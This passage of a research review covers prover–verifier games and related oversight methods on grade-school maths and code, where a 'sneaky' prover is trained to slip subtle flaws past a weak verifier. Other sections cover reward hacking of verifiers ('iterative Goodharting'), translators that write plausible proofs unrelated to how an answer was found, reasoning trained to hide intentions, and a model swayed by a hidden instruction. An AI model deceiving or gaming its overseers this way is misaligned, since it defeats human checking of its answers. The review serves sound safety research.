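- *Soundness*: for every prover π′ in the same model family as π and every problem x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness requires the verifier to resist deception by provers from the same family, not by every possible deceiver. This is because, in practice, people need to decide whether to trust answers from a model of a given size, design and training, so the verifier only has to withstand models like that one.

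Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this definition of completeness mixes up the prover's ability to solve problems with the verifier's ability to judge solutions. A prover that solves only 60% of problems doesn't meet the definition, even if the verifier judges every one of its solutions correctly. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the prover's solution whenever it is correct. This is the better definition of checkability because it doesn't depend on how good the prover is at maths.

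No neural network will meet either condition for every problem. Kirchner and colleagues therefore looked for approximate versions in their experiments, in which the helpful prover is usually right, the verifier accepts most of its correct solutions, and the verifier rarely accepts wrong solutions from an attacker with limited training.

To train for both conditions, they have one prover play two roles. Let h(x) be its solution in the *helpful* role and s(x) its solution in the *sneaky* role. The verifier maximises

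−½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), correct(x, s(x)))]

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a loss that is zero only when the score equals the truth. The prover maximises

½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), correct(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − correct(x, s(x)))]

The second input to r is 1 if the solution fits the role (correct for the helpful role, incorrect for the sneaky role) and 0 otherwise. The reward r must be higher for any solution that fits the role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score.

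Kirchner and colleagues prove that when the verifier moves first, the players are at a Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness hold. It is easy to see why the two conditions are sufficient. If both hold, the helpful role already earns the maximum, the sneaky role can't get any wrong solution accepted, and the verifier makes no mistakes, so no player gains by changing strategy.

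For the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium. The verifier moves first and could choose to judge everything correctly, so its loss must be zero. If the prover got a problem wrong in the helpful role, it could earn more by switching to a correct solution. If the verifier gave any wrong solution a score above zero, the prover would write that solution in the sneaky role, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero.

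Real models don't match the theorem's assumptions. The theorem allows the prover to be any function that assigns one solution to each problem, but a language model picks its words partly at random and can represent only some functions. Training may also fail to find an equilibrium. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the verifier can judge every solution correctly, which may not be true of a weak model. The theorem therefore shows that the incentives are right, but not that a weak verifier can learn to respond to them.

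*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) found a further gap in the theory of the original game. Equilibria are guaranteed to match valid proof systems only if the verifier can reach zero error. If it can't, then for some problems that have a valid proof system, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for having found one.

A proof system requires a limit on the verifier's error for every problem, and training on average loss doesn't guarantee one. Suppose one verifier is always wrong on 1% of problems and right on the rest, while another has a 5% chance of error on every problem. Training on average loss favours the first, but only the second meets the requirement, because a prover can fool the first every time on the problems it gets wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the game again corresponds to a proof system if both players' losses depend on the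 worst case. But worst-case loss is hard to train for, because the worst problem may not be in the training data.

### A round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, and added about 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT had generated. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half. Both models came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the prover's initial training used about 1,000 times as much computing power as the verifier's.

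Each round has four steps:

1. The experimenter collects solutions to the verifier's half of the problems. In the first round, they all come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from the provers of earlier rounds replace some of them, while the total stays the same. Half of the solutions from each source are correct and half are incorrect.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the Bradley–Terry comparison familiar from reward models. A small penalty on large scores keeps them centred near zero.
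3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning on the other half of the problems. A random draw assigns it the helpful or the sneaky role each time, and the prompt tells it which one to play. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer and tells the prover not to point it out.
4. Training stops when the incorrect solutions from the sneaky role score as highly as the correct ones from the helpful role. The new solutions then become available for the next round.

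Both models start every round from their original weights, and only the pool of solutions carries over. So if the verifier is harder to fool in round 4 than in round 1, it must be because of the solutions it trained on rather than extra training.

Because the same model plays both roles, the deceiver always has the same underlying ability as the model that people would eventually use. A separate, less capable deceiver might miss weaknesses that the helpful prover could exploit. But training for one role can affect the other. The helpful prover's accuracy rose during most of each round but fell towards the end, and Kirchner and colleagues think the shared weights may be the cause.

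### Why the strong model also has to deceive

A helpful prover's mistakes aren't designed to fool the verifier, and they become rarer as the prover improves. A verifier that has seen only these mistakes hasn't been trained on errors written to escape notice. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) draws the same distinction theoretically. A verifier trained on ordinary examples can correctly judge new reasoning of the same kind, but it may become unreliable if someone edits a faulty proof in response to its feedback. Reinforcement learning against the verifier's score is similar, because it adjusts the prover in response to the verifier's feedback thousands of times.

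Training can go badly wrong without a deceptive prover, as it did when Anil and colleagues tried cooperative training. A prover in the sneaky role writes false cases that a purely cooperative prover would never write, and each trick that fools the verifier goes into the verifier's next set of examples. The trick then stops working, so the prover has to find another.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of how the errors in sneaky solutions changed between rounds of training. One problem says that Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is therefore 45. The round 1 solution has Shawna's age right, at 9, but gives 5 × 9 as 36. By round 3, the arithmetic is right, but the solution multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father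 75. The verifier can no longer find the error by checking the arithmetic and has to compare the solution with the problem.

To see whether this was a general trend, Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of the sneaky solutions. The lowest-rated portion of each solution stayed poor in every round, so GPT-4 could still detect a flaw. The average rating rose, which means the rest of the solution became sounder.

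*Verify to Amplify* (2026) develops a way to learn a verifier that checks reasoning step by step, with formal guarantees that hold even if an adversary writes the reasoning. The method addresses soundness directly, but it leaves the strong model unchanged, so the model doesn't learn to write solutions that are easier to check.

### Three rewards

The theorem leaves open exactly how to combine correctness with the verifier's score. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards.

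*Signed relative convincingness* compares each solution's score with the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem in the same role. A solution that scores above the average earns the difference if it fits the role and loses that amount if it doesn't. Every solution at or below the average gets −1, whether or not it fits the role.

*Correctness-gated convincingness* is simpler. A solution that fits the role gets the verifier's score, and any other gets a fixed penalty (−2 in the experiments). The penalty has to be lower than any score the verifier is likely to give, so this reward needs scores with a stable zero point.

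With *convincingness only*, there are no roles, and the reward is the verifier's score.

Suppose the prover, in the helpful role, writes four solutions to a problem. The verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1, and only the second and third are correct. The average score is 0.5, so the scores relative to the average are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Solution | Score | Correct? | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Convincingness only |
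|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | −1.5 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | No | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Rewarding only convincingness would make solution 1 more likely, although it is wrong. The other two rewards both favour solution 2 but differ on solution 3. The average reward for the four solutions is −0.75 under both. Solution 3 is above that average with the gated reward, so training would tend to reinforce it. With the signed reward, a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier scores no better than an unconvincing wrong one, so solution 3 is below average and training would tend to discourage it.

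In the sneaky role, the same four solutions would earn 1.5, −0.5, −1 and −1 under the signed reward, and 2, −2, −2 and −1 under the gated reward. Solution 1 would earn the most under both.

The signed reward breaks the theorem's rule that any solution that fits the role must earn more than any that doesn't. Solutions 3 and 4 get the same reward even though only one is correct. A wrong solution 0.1 above the average would get −0.1, more than the −1 for a correct solution below the average. The gated reward follows the rule as long as −2 is below every score, but the signed reward worked better in practice.

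With the signed reward, both roles became steadily more convincing within each round. In the sneaky role, the prover needed more and more training steps in later rounds to reliably produce wrong answers that still convinced the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy improved from round to round but stayed below that of a model trained only for correctness. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

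The gated reward did not produce steady progress. The number of steps the sneaky role needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. In the sneaky role, the prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different writing styles. A verifier could then tell correct answers from wrong ones by recognising the style, without learning any mathematics.

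They tested this by training a very small model to tell which role had produced a solution. Its score was the probability that it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so guessing would score 0.5. With the signed reward, the score reached nearly 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last. With the gated reward, the two roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training.

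This fits the suspected explanation but doesn't prove it. The signed reward may help because it penalises unconvincing solutions in both roles, which keeps both close to whatever style the verifier currently accepts. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that the gated reward may need better settings or more rounds.

They call convincingness-only training "iterative Goodharting", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, by which point it had learned to satisfy the verifier with mostly wrong answers. The verifier then trained on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions from throughout the round. This made the verifier harder to exploit in later rounds, so deceptive examples can also come from training without a separate sneaky role. But the protection didn't always extend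 to attackers trained with the signed or gated reward. A pilot study with design flaws also didn't find that people became significantly better at judging the solutions.

### Are the verifiers harder to fool?

The sneaky role might take longer to fool the verifier during training only because it shares its weights with the helpful role. To rule this out, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers with no helpful role, each using one of the three rewards, to attack the verifiers from five rounds of training with the signed reward. An attacker using the signed or gated reward succeeded if at least 95% of its solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. A convincingness-only attacker succeeded if its accuracy fell below 20%.

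Attackers generally needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers from after the initial round. When it had a thousandth, the signed and convincingness-only attackers found weaknesses until round 4. The gated and convincingness-only attacks matter most because the verifiers hadn't trained on solutions from provers trained with those rewards.

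These results still fall far short of soundness as defined. An attacker that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000, or by using the verifier's internal workings, which none of these attackers did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) contrasts this kind of training with self-proving models, which learn to convince a fixed, hand-written verifier. This verifier checks every answer when the model is in use, and it must be sound against every possible prover. A learned verifier can handle ordinary written explanations, for which nobody knows how to write such a checking program, but researchers can only test its soundness, not prove it.

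Another test measured how well the verifier chooses among solutions from the helpful prover. For each problem, Kirchner and colleagues took n solutions, half of them correct, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. A random choice would be right half the time. Larger groups test the highest scores harder, because a single wrong solution with an inflated score can lead the verifier to choose wrongly. To get large balanced groups, the researchers generated up to 2,560 solutions per problem.

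Verifiers from later rounds made better choices. This can't be because the prover solved more problems, since half of the solutions were always correct. But each verifier chose among solutions from its own round's prover, so part of the improvement may come from later solutions being easier to judge, which is one of the method's aims. The test doesn't separate this from an improvement in the verifier. It also doesn't measure resistance to deception, because the incorrect solutions are the helpful prover's honest mistakes.

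Kim and Lee reproduced the game with openly available models, using Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the prover and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the verifier. They made several changes to speed up training, such as giving the prover the correct answer in the sneaky role so that it didn't have to work out which answer to avoid. In round 4, the sneaky role failed to match the helpful role's scores even after eight passes through the training data. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell partway through a round, as in the original. Kim and Lee address this loss of accuracy with a separate translator model that rewrites finished solutions.

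This makes it less likely that the verifier's progress depended on OpenAI's particular models. But Kim and Lee didn't replicate the experiment exactly. They also didn't run the separate attacks, so the sneaky role's failure in round 4 might reflect a weak attacker as well as a strong verifier.

### How large can the gap be?

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the signed-reward training with verifiers of different sizes, which they measured by the computing power used in initial training.

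| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (one ten-thousandth) | Unstable training, with a weak prover and solutions that are hard to read |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹·⁸ (one thousandth to about one sixty-third) | Stable training, with much the same pattern across sizes |
| 10⁰ (equal) | A strong prover, but solutions that are hard to read and a verifier that doesn't become more robust |

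With the smallest verifier, the prover learned to fill its solutions with empty phrases. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly writes that it will define some useful concepts, then gives the answer as 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the solutions at all. Its scores would then reflect only superficial features, and training the prover to raise those scores would make its solutions worse.

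Kirchner and colleagues suggest that an equally capable verifier fails because the prover can predict the mistakes of a model very similar to itself, and so always finds new ways to fool the verifier. Training also puts less pressure on the prover to write simply if the verifier can follow whatever the prover can. Training the prover only for convincingness gave a similar pattern, in which verifiers with about 0.3% to 1% of the prover's computing power gained the most robustness, while smaller and equal-sized ones gained less.

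These boundaries are uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for the verifier at 10⁻³ and used the same mixture for the other sizes, so the failures at both extremes may be partly due to poor settings. In a preliminary run of their own version of the game, Kim and Lee replaced the verifier with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and saw little improvement in the clarity of the solutions.

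The failure at 10⁻⁴ matters more for overseeing superhuman models than the failure at equal size, because nobody can choose how wide the gap between such a model and people will be. Kirchner and colleagues tested one possible answer, which is to train against a verifier of suitable size and hope that people also find the solutions clear. This leaves open what to do if the prover is so advanced that any verifier strong enough to check its work is also beyond human understanding.

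### Beyond grade-school maths

Kirchner and colleagues ran all their experiments on one set of fairly easy problems with standard solutions. These problems usually take only a few lines of arithmetic, so a verifier can catch many errors by checking each calculation and comparing the numbers with those in the problem. But a long proof or a large program may contain an error that no single step reveals. The method also needs tasks on which someone can justify an answer in words. As Kirchner and colleagues point out, people easily recognise faces but struggle to explain how.

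The training uses ground truth both to provide the labels the verifier learns from and to determine whether the prover's solution fits its role. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained on many kinds of problems with known answers will also write checkable solutions to other kinds, but they didn't test this. For problems without known answers, they suggest that a verifier could rely on signals such as whether several solutions agree.

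The labels are also crude, because they depend only on the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out counts as correct, and the verifier learns to accept it. This may be rare on short arithmetic problems, but it would matter more for yes-or-no questions, where a careless argument can reach the right answer by chance half the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested several games of this type on the harder task of deciding whether a Python program meets a written specification. They took human solutions to programming problems and had GPT-4o-mini insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. All the games gave somewhat higher accuracy than training the verifier alone. The largest improvement, around 11%, came from games in which the verifier could question the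 prover over several rounds instead of receiving a single message.

Part of that improvement may come from a weak baseline. The verifier that trained alone started out rejecting too many programs, and training it only on its correct guesses made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its guesses with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose considerably, while the average accuracy of the games changed little.

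## Does making answers checkable cost accuracy?

Kim and Lee report that the helpful prover in the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues solved about 60% of problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a *legibility tax*, the accuracy a model loses when its answers have to be checkable as well as correct. If the tax is large, developers have a reason to skip checkability training.

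People struggled to judge the solutions of the more accurate model, which was trained only for correctness. Its solutions grew longer as it learned to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The helpful prover ended up about as readable as the starting model and considerably more accurate. Checkability training therefore reduced accuracy only relative to the correctness-only model. Kirchner and colleagues note that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, but they know of no principled way to choose when.

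### Where the loss could come from

A language model computes each word from the words before it, so writing out a solution is also how it works the problem out. In the original game, the same text has to persuade the verifier. A prover might leave out a second attempt that would have caught a mistake, because including it would make the solution less convincing. Kirchner and colleagues say that they may have limited the prover's accuracy by training its reasoning to be legible, so their measurement of the trade-off may be "overly pessimistic."

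Unreadable reasoning can be useful to a model. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that DeepSeek's R1 and some other reasoning models often mix nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then give a coherent answer. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%. But the cut also left the reasoning unfinished. When models answered the same question many times, illegible reasoning had no real correlation with success. The illegible passages may contain necessary work that the model could have written clearly.

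Asking a model to present its answer in a particular way can lower its accuracy, even without training. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that models reason and write worse when they have to answer in a structured format such as JSON. Most of the loss came from the instruction alone, before any software enforced the format. This is only an analogy, because writing a proof for a weak reader is a different demand.

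The loss could also come from the sneaky role, which shares its weights with the helpful one, or from a reward that penalises correct but unconvincing solutions. If the prover mainly lacks space to reason, a private scratchpad might be enough to fix the problem. If learning to deceive makes the prover worse at solving problems, a model that never plays the sneaky role should solve them instead.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

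Kirchner and colleagues suggested training a second model to turn finished reasoning into a readable proof. Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a *decoupled prover–verifier game*. They train a *solver* only for correctness and then freeze it. A *translator* reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution for the verifier.

Let s(x) be the solver's solution to problem x, and τ(s(x)) the translator's version of it. Kim and Lee want three conditions to hold for every problem:

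- *Faithfulness*: τ(s(x)) has the same final answer as s(x).
- *Completeness*: if the final answer of τ(s(x)) is correct, the verifier gives it a score of 1.
- *Soundness*: the verifier gives a score of 0 to every solution with an incorrect answer.

None of these conditions requires the answer to be correct, because the solver is responsible for correctness. If the solver gets 57 of 100 problems right, an ideal translator keeps all 100 answers, and an ideal verifier accepts the 57 correct ones and rejects the other 43. Soundness is stricter here than in the original game because it covers any text, not just solutions from provers of the same family.

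The translator has a faithful role and a sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it sees the true answer y and writes a convincing solution τ′ with a different one. In theory, the translator maximises

½ E[r(v(x, τ(s)), faithful(s, τ(s)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, τ′(s, y)), 1 − correct(x, τ′(s, y)))]

where r is the same kind of reward as in the original game. The only substantial change is that the first half now asks whether the solution is faithful, not whether it is correct. Kim and Lee prove that, when the verifier moves first, the players are at an equilibrium if and only if the three conditions hold. Like the original theorem, this assumes that a perfect verifier is possible.

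### When the solver is wrong

If the solver's answer is wrong, the formula rewards the faithful translator for defending it, so the translator tries to trick the verifier in both roles. This does no harm at the equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer. But a real verifier makes mistakes, and the translator would learn to exploit them even in the faithful role, which is the one people would use.

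Kim and Lee therefore use a different reward in training. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and the training program standardises the verifier's scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A version gets −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if its score is average or below. Any other version gets its standardised score if the solver was right, or the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

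Suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer, and the verifier scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Version | Standardised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, version 2 earns more than version 1, so the translator gains less from making a wrong answer as convincing as possible. But versions 3 and 4, which the verifier rightly doubts, still earn the least because they receive a flat penalty of 2. In any group of four, a convincing version loses less than that, because no standardised score can exceed 1.73. Even version 1 earns slightly more than the group's average reward of −1.45, so training would slightly reinforce it. The change of sign weakens the incentive to defend wrong answers but doesn't reverse it,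 whereas dropping the flat penalty for unconvincing versions of wrong answers would reverse it.

The translator also gets −2 for correcting a mistake, so it has no incentive to make the system more accurate than its solver.

### What the test found

Kim and Lee used the same models as in their version of the original game, with Llama 2 as both solver and translator and Qwen2 as the verifier. They took 16,000 problems from an enlarged set of grade-school word problems, gave half to the verifier and half to the other models, and ran eight rounds of training. The figures below are for 1,024 test problems.

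| Model | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| Trained solver | 57.0 |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9 |
| Their version of the original game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers. The sneaky role needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, so the verifier seems to have become more robust.

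The design almost guarantees that translation will preserve accuracy, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. A program that copied the solver's solution unchanged would score 57.0%, with perfect faithfulness. The result is therefore evidence against a legibility tax only if the translated solutions are easier to check, and there is little evidence that they are. Kim and Lee ran no study with people. They observe that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, and they give some examples.

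A shorter solution can be harder to check. In one example, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. The solver writes 3 × 42 = 126 and 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gives the 42 and the 126, then states the answer as 168 without adding them. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers and states the answer as 126. Because the faithful solution leaves out the addition that would show which answer is right, the verifier has to do it.

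Kim and Lee report the verifier's average scores during training, but not how many correct translated solutions it accepted on the test problems. Without that number, readers can't tell whether there was a legibility tax in the form of correct solutions that the verifier rejected. Suppose one prover solves 60 of 100 problems and the verifier accepts all 60 solutions, while a more accurate solver gets 80 right but the verifier accepts only 55 of their translations. Someone who relies on the verifier would get fewer usable answers from the more accurate system.

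The comparison with the original game is also uneven, because that game's prover had to write its proof straight away, whereas the translator could first read a complete solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the accuracy loss, and they leave testing this to future work. Their larger gap, about 35 points compared with 20 in the original, may also reflect their models and settings. Their starting model could solve hardly any of the problems, while the original prover already did fairly well.

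Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and all the problems are of one easy kind. On harder problems, the verifier may fail even when the proof is clear. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had a language model question another model about its answers before accepting or rejecting them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert-level questions, the accuracy of these verdicts fell to near chance because the questioner lacked the knowledge to judge the answers.

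### Training with a weaker partner

In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) try to keep a strong model's reasoning accessible without a translator. The model in training and a frozen copy of its starting version write each solution together, and a coin flip decides which of them writes each new word. Only the model in training learns from the reward, and it gets more reward if it writes things that its weaker partner can continue correctly. The approach builds on *Tandem Training for Language Models* (2025), in which strong models quickly dropped jargon and remained more accurate than their partners.

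Jiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in four attempts, both when the model worked alone and when it alternated reasoning steps with its partner. "Surprise" is the average negative natural log of the probability that the partner gave to each next piece of the strong model's text, so lower values mean more predictable reasoning.

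| Training | Alone (%) | With partner (%) | Partner's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.56 | 52.40 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped earlier | 53.14 | 50.60 | 0.114 |
| GRPO, strong penalty for drifting from the partner | 50.15 | 49.15 | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.85 | 54.74 | 0.118 |

The drift penalty made the reasoning more predictable but lowered accuracy by more than five points. Tandem training lowered accuracy by less than one point, although each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points, so a small loss could have gone unnoticed. Stopping ordinary training early also made the reasoning more predictable and lowered accuracy, which supports the suspicion that some of the original legibility tax depends on when training stops.

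Predictable text isn't necessarily checkable, because a weak model may find a common mistake predictable. Tandem training has no sneaky role, so the partner never learns to reject misleading solutions. Jiao and colleagues caution that the pair can succeed without the weaker model understanding the stronger one, for instance if each does part of the reasoning independently.

### A valid proof and a true account

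One objection to translation is that the proof may not show how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if the final answers match. In research on reasoning models, "faithful" usually means that the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Kim and Lee's prompt asks the translator to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward depends only on the answer. If the solver had guessed 168, the translator could supply sound arithmetic that the solver never did.

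*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) produced this fault on purpose. It trained a model on prompts that included the correct answer and an instruction to write plausible reasoning for it, so the model learned to justify a conclusion it already had. The translator works under similar conditions, except that it also sees the solver's working.

Kirchner and colleagues reply that explaining how a model reasoned and showing that its answer is correct are separate aims, and that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. Interactive proofs also separate these aims, because the prover doesn't have to reveal how it found the proof. Some are *zero knowledge*, meaning that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions earlier work that extends this idea to people questioning language models, under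 idealised assumptions about the person.

The reply is convincing when a proof settles the question by itself. If 42 + 126 = 168, the library lent 168 books however the solver reached that answer. But the proof has to contain every step that matters, and a writer who already knows the answer can easily skip one. *CoTranslator* (2026), which rewrites a strong model's solutions as training material for a weaker one, includes a checklist of signs that reasoning relies on a known answer. One sign is an unsupported jump, like the one from 126 to 168 in the library example. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) also trains a model to rewrite solutions for a student, with instructions to remove dead ends and fill in missing steps. That model receives only solutions with correct answers, so it never has to present a wrong answer.

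A valid argument is not enough when people want to know about the model itself. Suppose a model recommends a supplier because of an instruction hidden in a document, and a translator writes a sound business case for the same supplier. All of its statements may be true, but a reader would learn nothing about the hidden instruction. Most practical decisions also can't be fully proved right, so a one-sided selection of true facts can mislead.

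*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning separately for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed). A translated proof could score well on legibility and badly on coverage. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) sets a more demanding standard for rewritten reasoning, which must keep the model's answer and let a reader predict how the model would answer an altered version of the question. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence about how legible their models' reasoning is, but they define legibility differently.

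Separating the solver from the translator has one advantage for people who monitor a model's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. In the decoupled game, the verifier's score never affects the solver, so an overseer could check the answer using the translated proof and search the solver's original reasoning for warning signs. But the overseer would still need to understand that reasoning, and in the original experiments, training for correctness alone made it unintelligible.

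## Can a strong model be rewarded for improving the weaker model's own answers?

In prover–verifier games, the strong model does the task and the weak model only judges the result. The weak model can instead do the task itself, as A did in the loop with B, using a critique, hint or explanation from the strong model. The strong model's reward then depends on the weak model's answer.

Researchers have trained helpers this way to criticise programs, explain solutions and tutor simulated students. Most of these researchers wanted better answers rather than better oversight, so their helpers are often no stronger than the models they help, and in one case much weaker.

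### Improvement over working alone

*WST* gives the reward in a general form. The helper writes instructions for a problem, the other model answers the problem K times with those instructions, and the helper's reward is

r = (1/K) × [g(y₁) + … + g(y_K)] − s

Here g scores an answer y, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The other model's average score on the same problem without instructions is s.

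Without s, the reward would mostly reflect how easy the problem is. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time alone and 85% with a hint, and a hard problem 5% of the time alone and 30% with a hint. Rewarding the score with help would give the harmful hint 0.85 and the useful hint 0.30, whereas rewarding the improvement gives them −0.05 and 0.25.

An algorithm that compares hints across problems therefore needs the baseline. The baseline cancels out in GRPO, but the experimenter still has to monitor it, because GRPO will reinforce the least harmful hint in a group even if they all make the other model worse. Even capable helpers can write harmful hints. When *WST* used GPT-4o-mini to write instructions without special training, the other models' results got slightly worse on two of the three benchmarks.

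Averaging over several answers makes it easier to tell a good hint from a mediocre one. Suppose one hint gives a 50% chance of success and another gives 30%. After one attempt with each, the better hint has the higher score only 35% of the time, and the two tie half the time. After ten attempts each, the better hint has the higher score 76% of the time. *WST* uses ten attempts for mathematics problems. For conversations it uses only one, because reward models grade each response on a continuous scale and exact ties are unlikely.

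In *WST*, the helper is the weaker model. It has 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters and instructs models with 7 or 8 billion. Training it improved the larger models' results by 98% on MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems), 45% on GSM8K (a set of grade-school problems) and 134% on a set of conversations. These gains are relative, so a 98% improvement would take a model from 40% correct to about 79%.

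A reward for improving another model's answers is much easier to exploit when the helper is the stronger model, because it can simply supply the answer. A small helper usually can't do the larger model's work, so it has to be useful in some other way.

### Rewarding a critic for the revision

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a critic for programming problems with a method called CTRL. A generator writes a program, the critic comments on it, and the generator revises it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The critic and the generator start as the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changes during training.

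Few critiques of a hard program lead to a working revision, so an untrained critic would rarely earn a reward to learn from. CTRL therefore begins with supervised training. The experimenter runs the generator's first program and shows the critic the results, such as the error message and the test that failed. The critic writes a critique using this information, then learns to write the same critique without it.

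Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows, and the generator revises each program once for every critique in the group.

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All figures are percentages of the whole set, and the same generator wrote and revised every program.

| Source of the critique | Final programs that pass | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong |
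|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after supervised training only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, five rounds of revision | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

CTRL repaired about as many programs as GPT-4o but broke fewer than half as many. After reinforcement learning, its critic scored 11.76% without seeing the test results, the same as an untrained critic that could see them.

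The trained critic could also help a stronger generator, GPT-4o, which passed 20.61% of the problems alone and 23.03% after one round with CTRL. On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.36%) than with CTRL (33.39%). Across three benchmarks, it averaged 44.75% with CTRL and 44.09% with the untrained critic, so there is little evidence that the training made the critic more useful to GPT-4o in general.

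Xie and colleagues report only a preliminary test of critics stronger than their generator, using untrained critics that could see the test results. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 14-billion-parameter critic increased the number of problems solved by 22%, while a 32-billion-parameter critic reduced it by 11%. Both figures are multiples of one ninth, so they probably reflect changes of one or two problems out of nine. The results don't show whether a larger critic is better or worse for a small generator.

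### Why a critic also has to judge

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics rewarded only for revisions become either too cautious or too aggressive. They trained a critic on grade-school mathematics problems with three different rewards:

- The *correctness reward* is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
- The *improvement reward* is the correctness of the revised answer minus the correctness of the draft.
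- The *repair reward* is 1 for turning a wrong draft into a right answer, 0.2 for keeping a right draft right, and 0 if the final answer is wrong.

With the correctness and improvement rewards, the critic learned to protect right drafts but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. These two rewards should work alike, since they differ only by the draft's score, which the critique can't change. With the repair reward, the critic got the *actor*, the model that writes the answers, to correct more wrong drafts, but kept leading it to turn right ones wrong.

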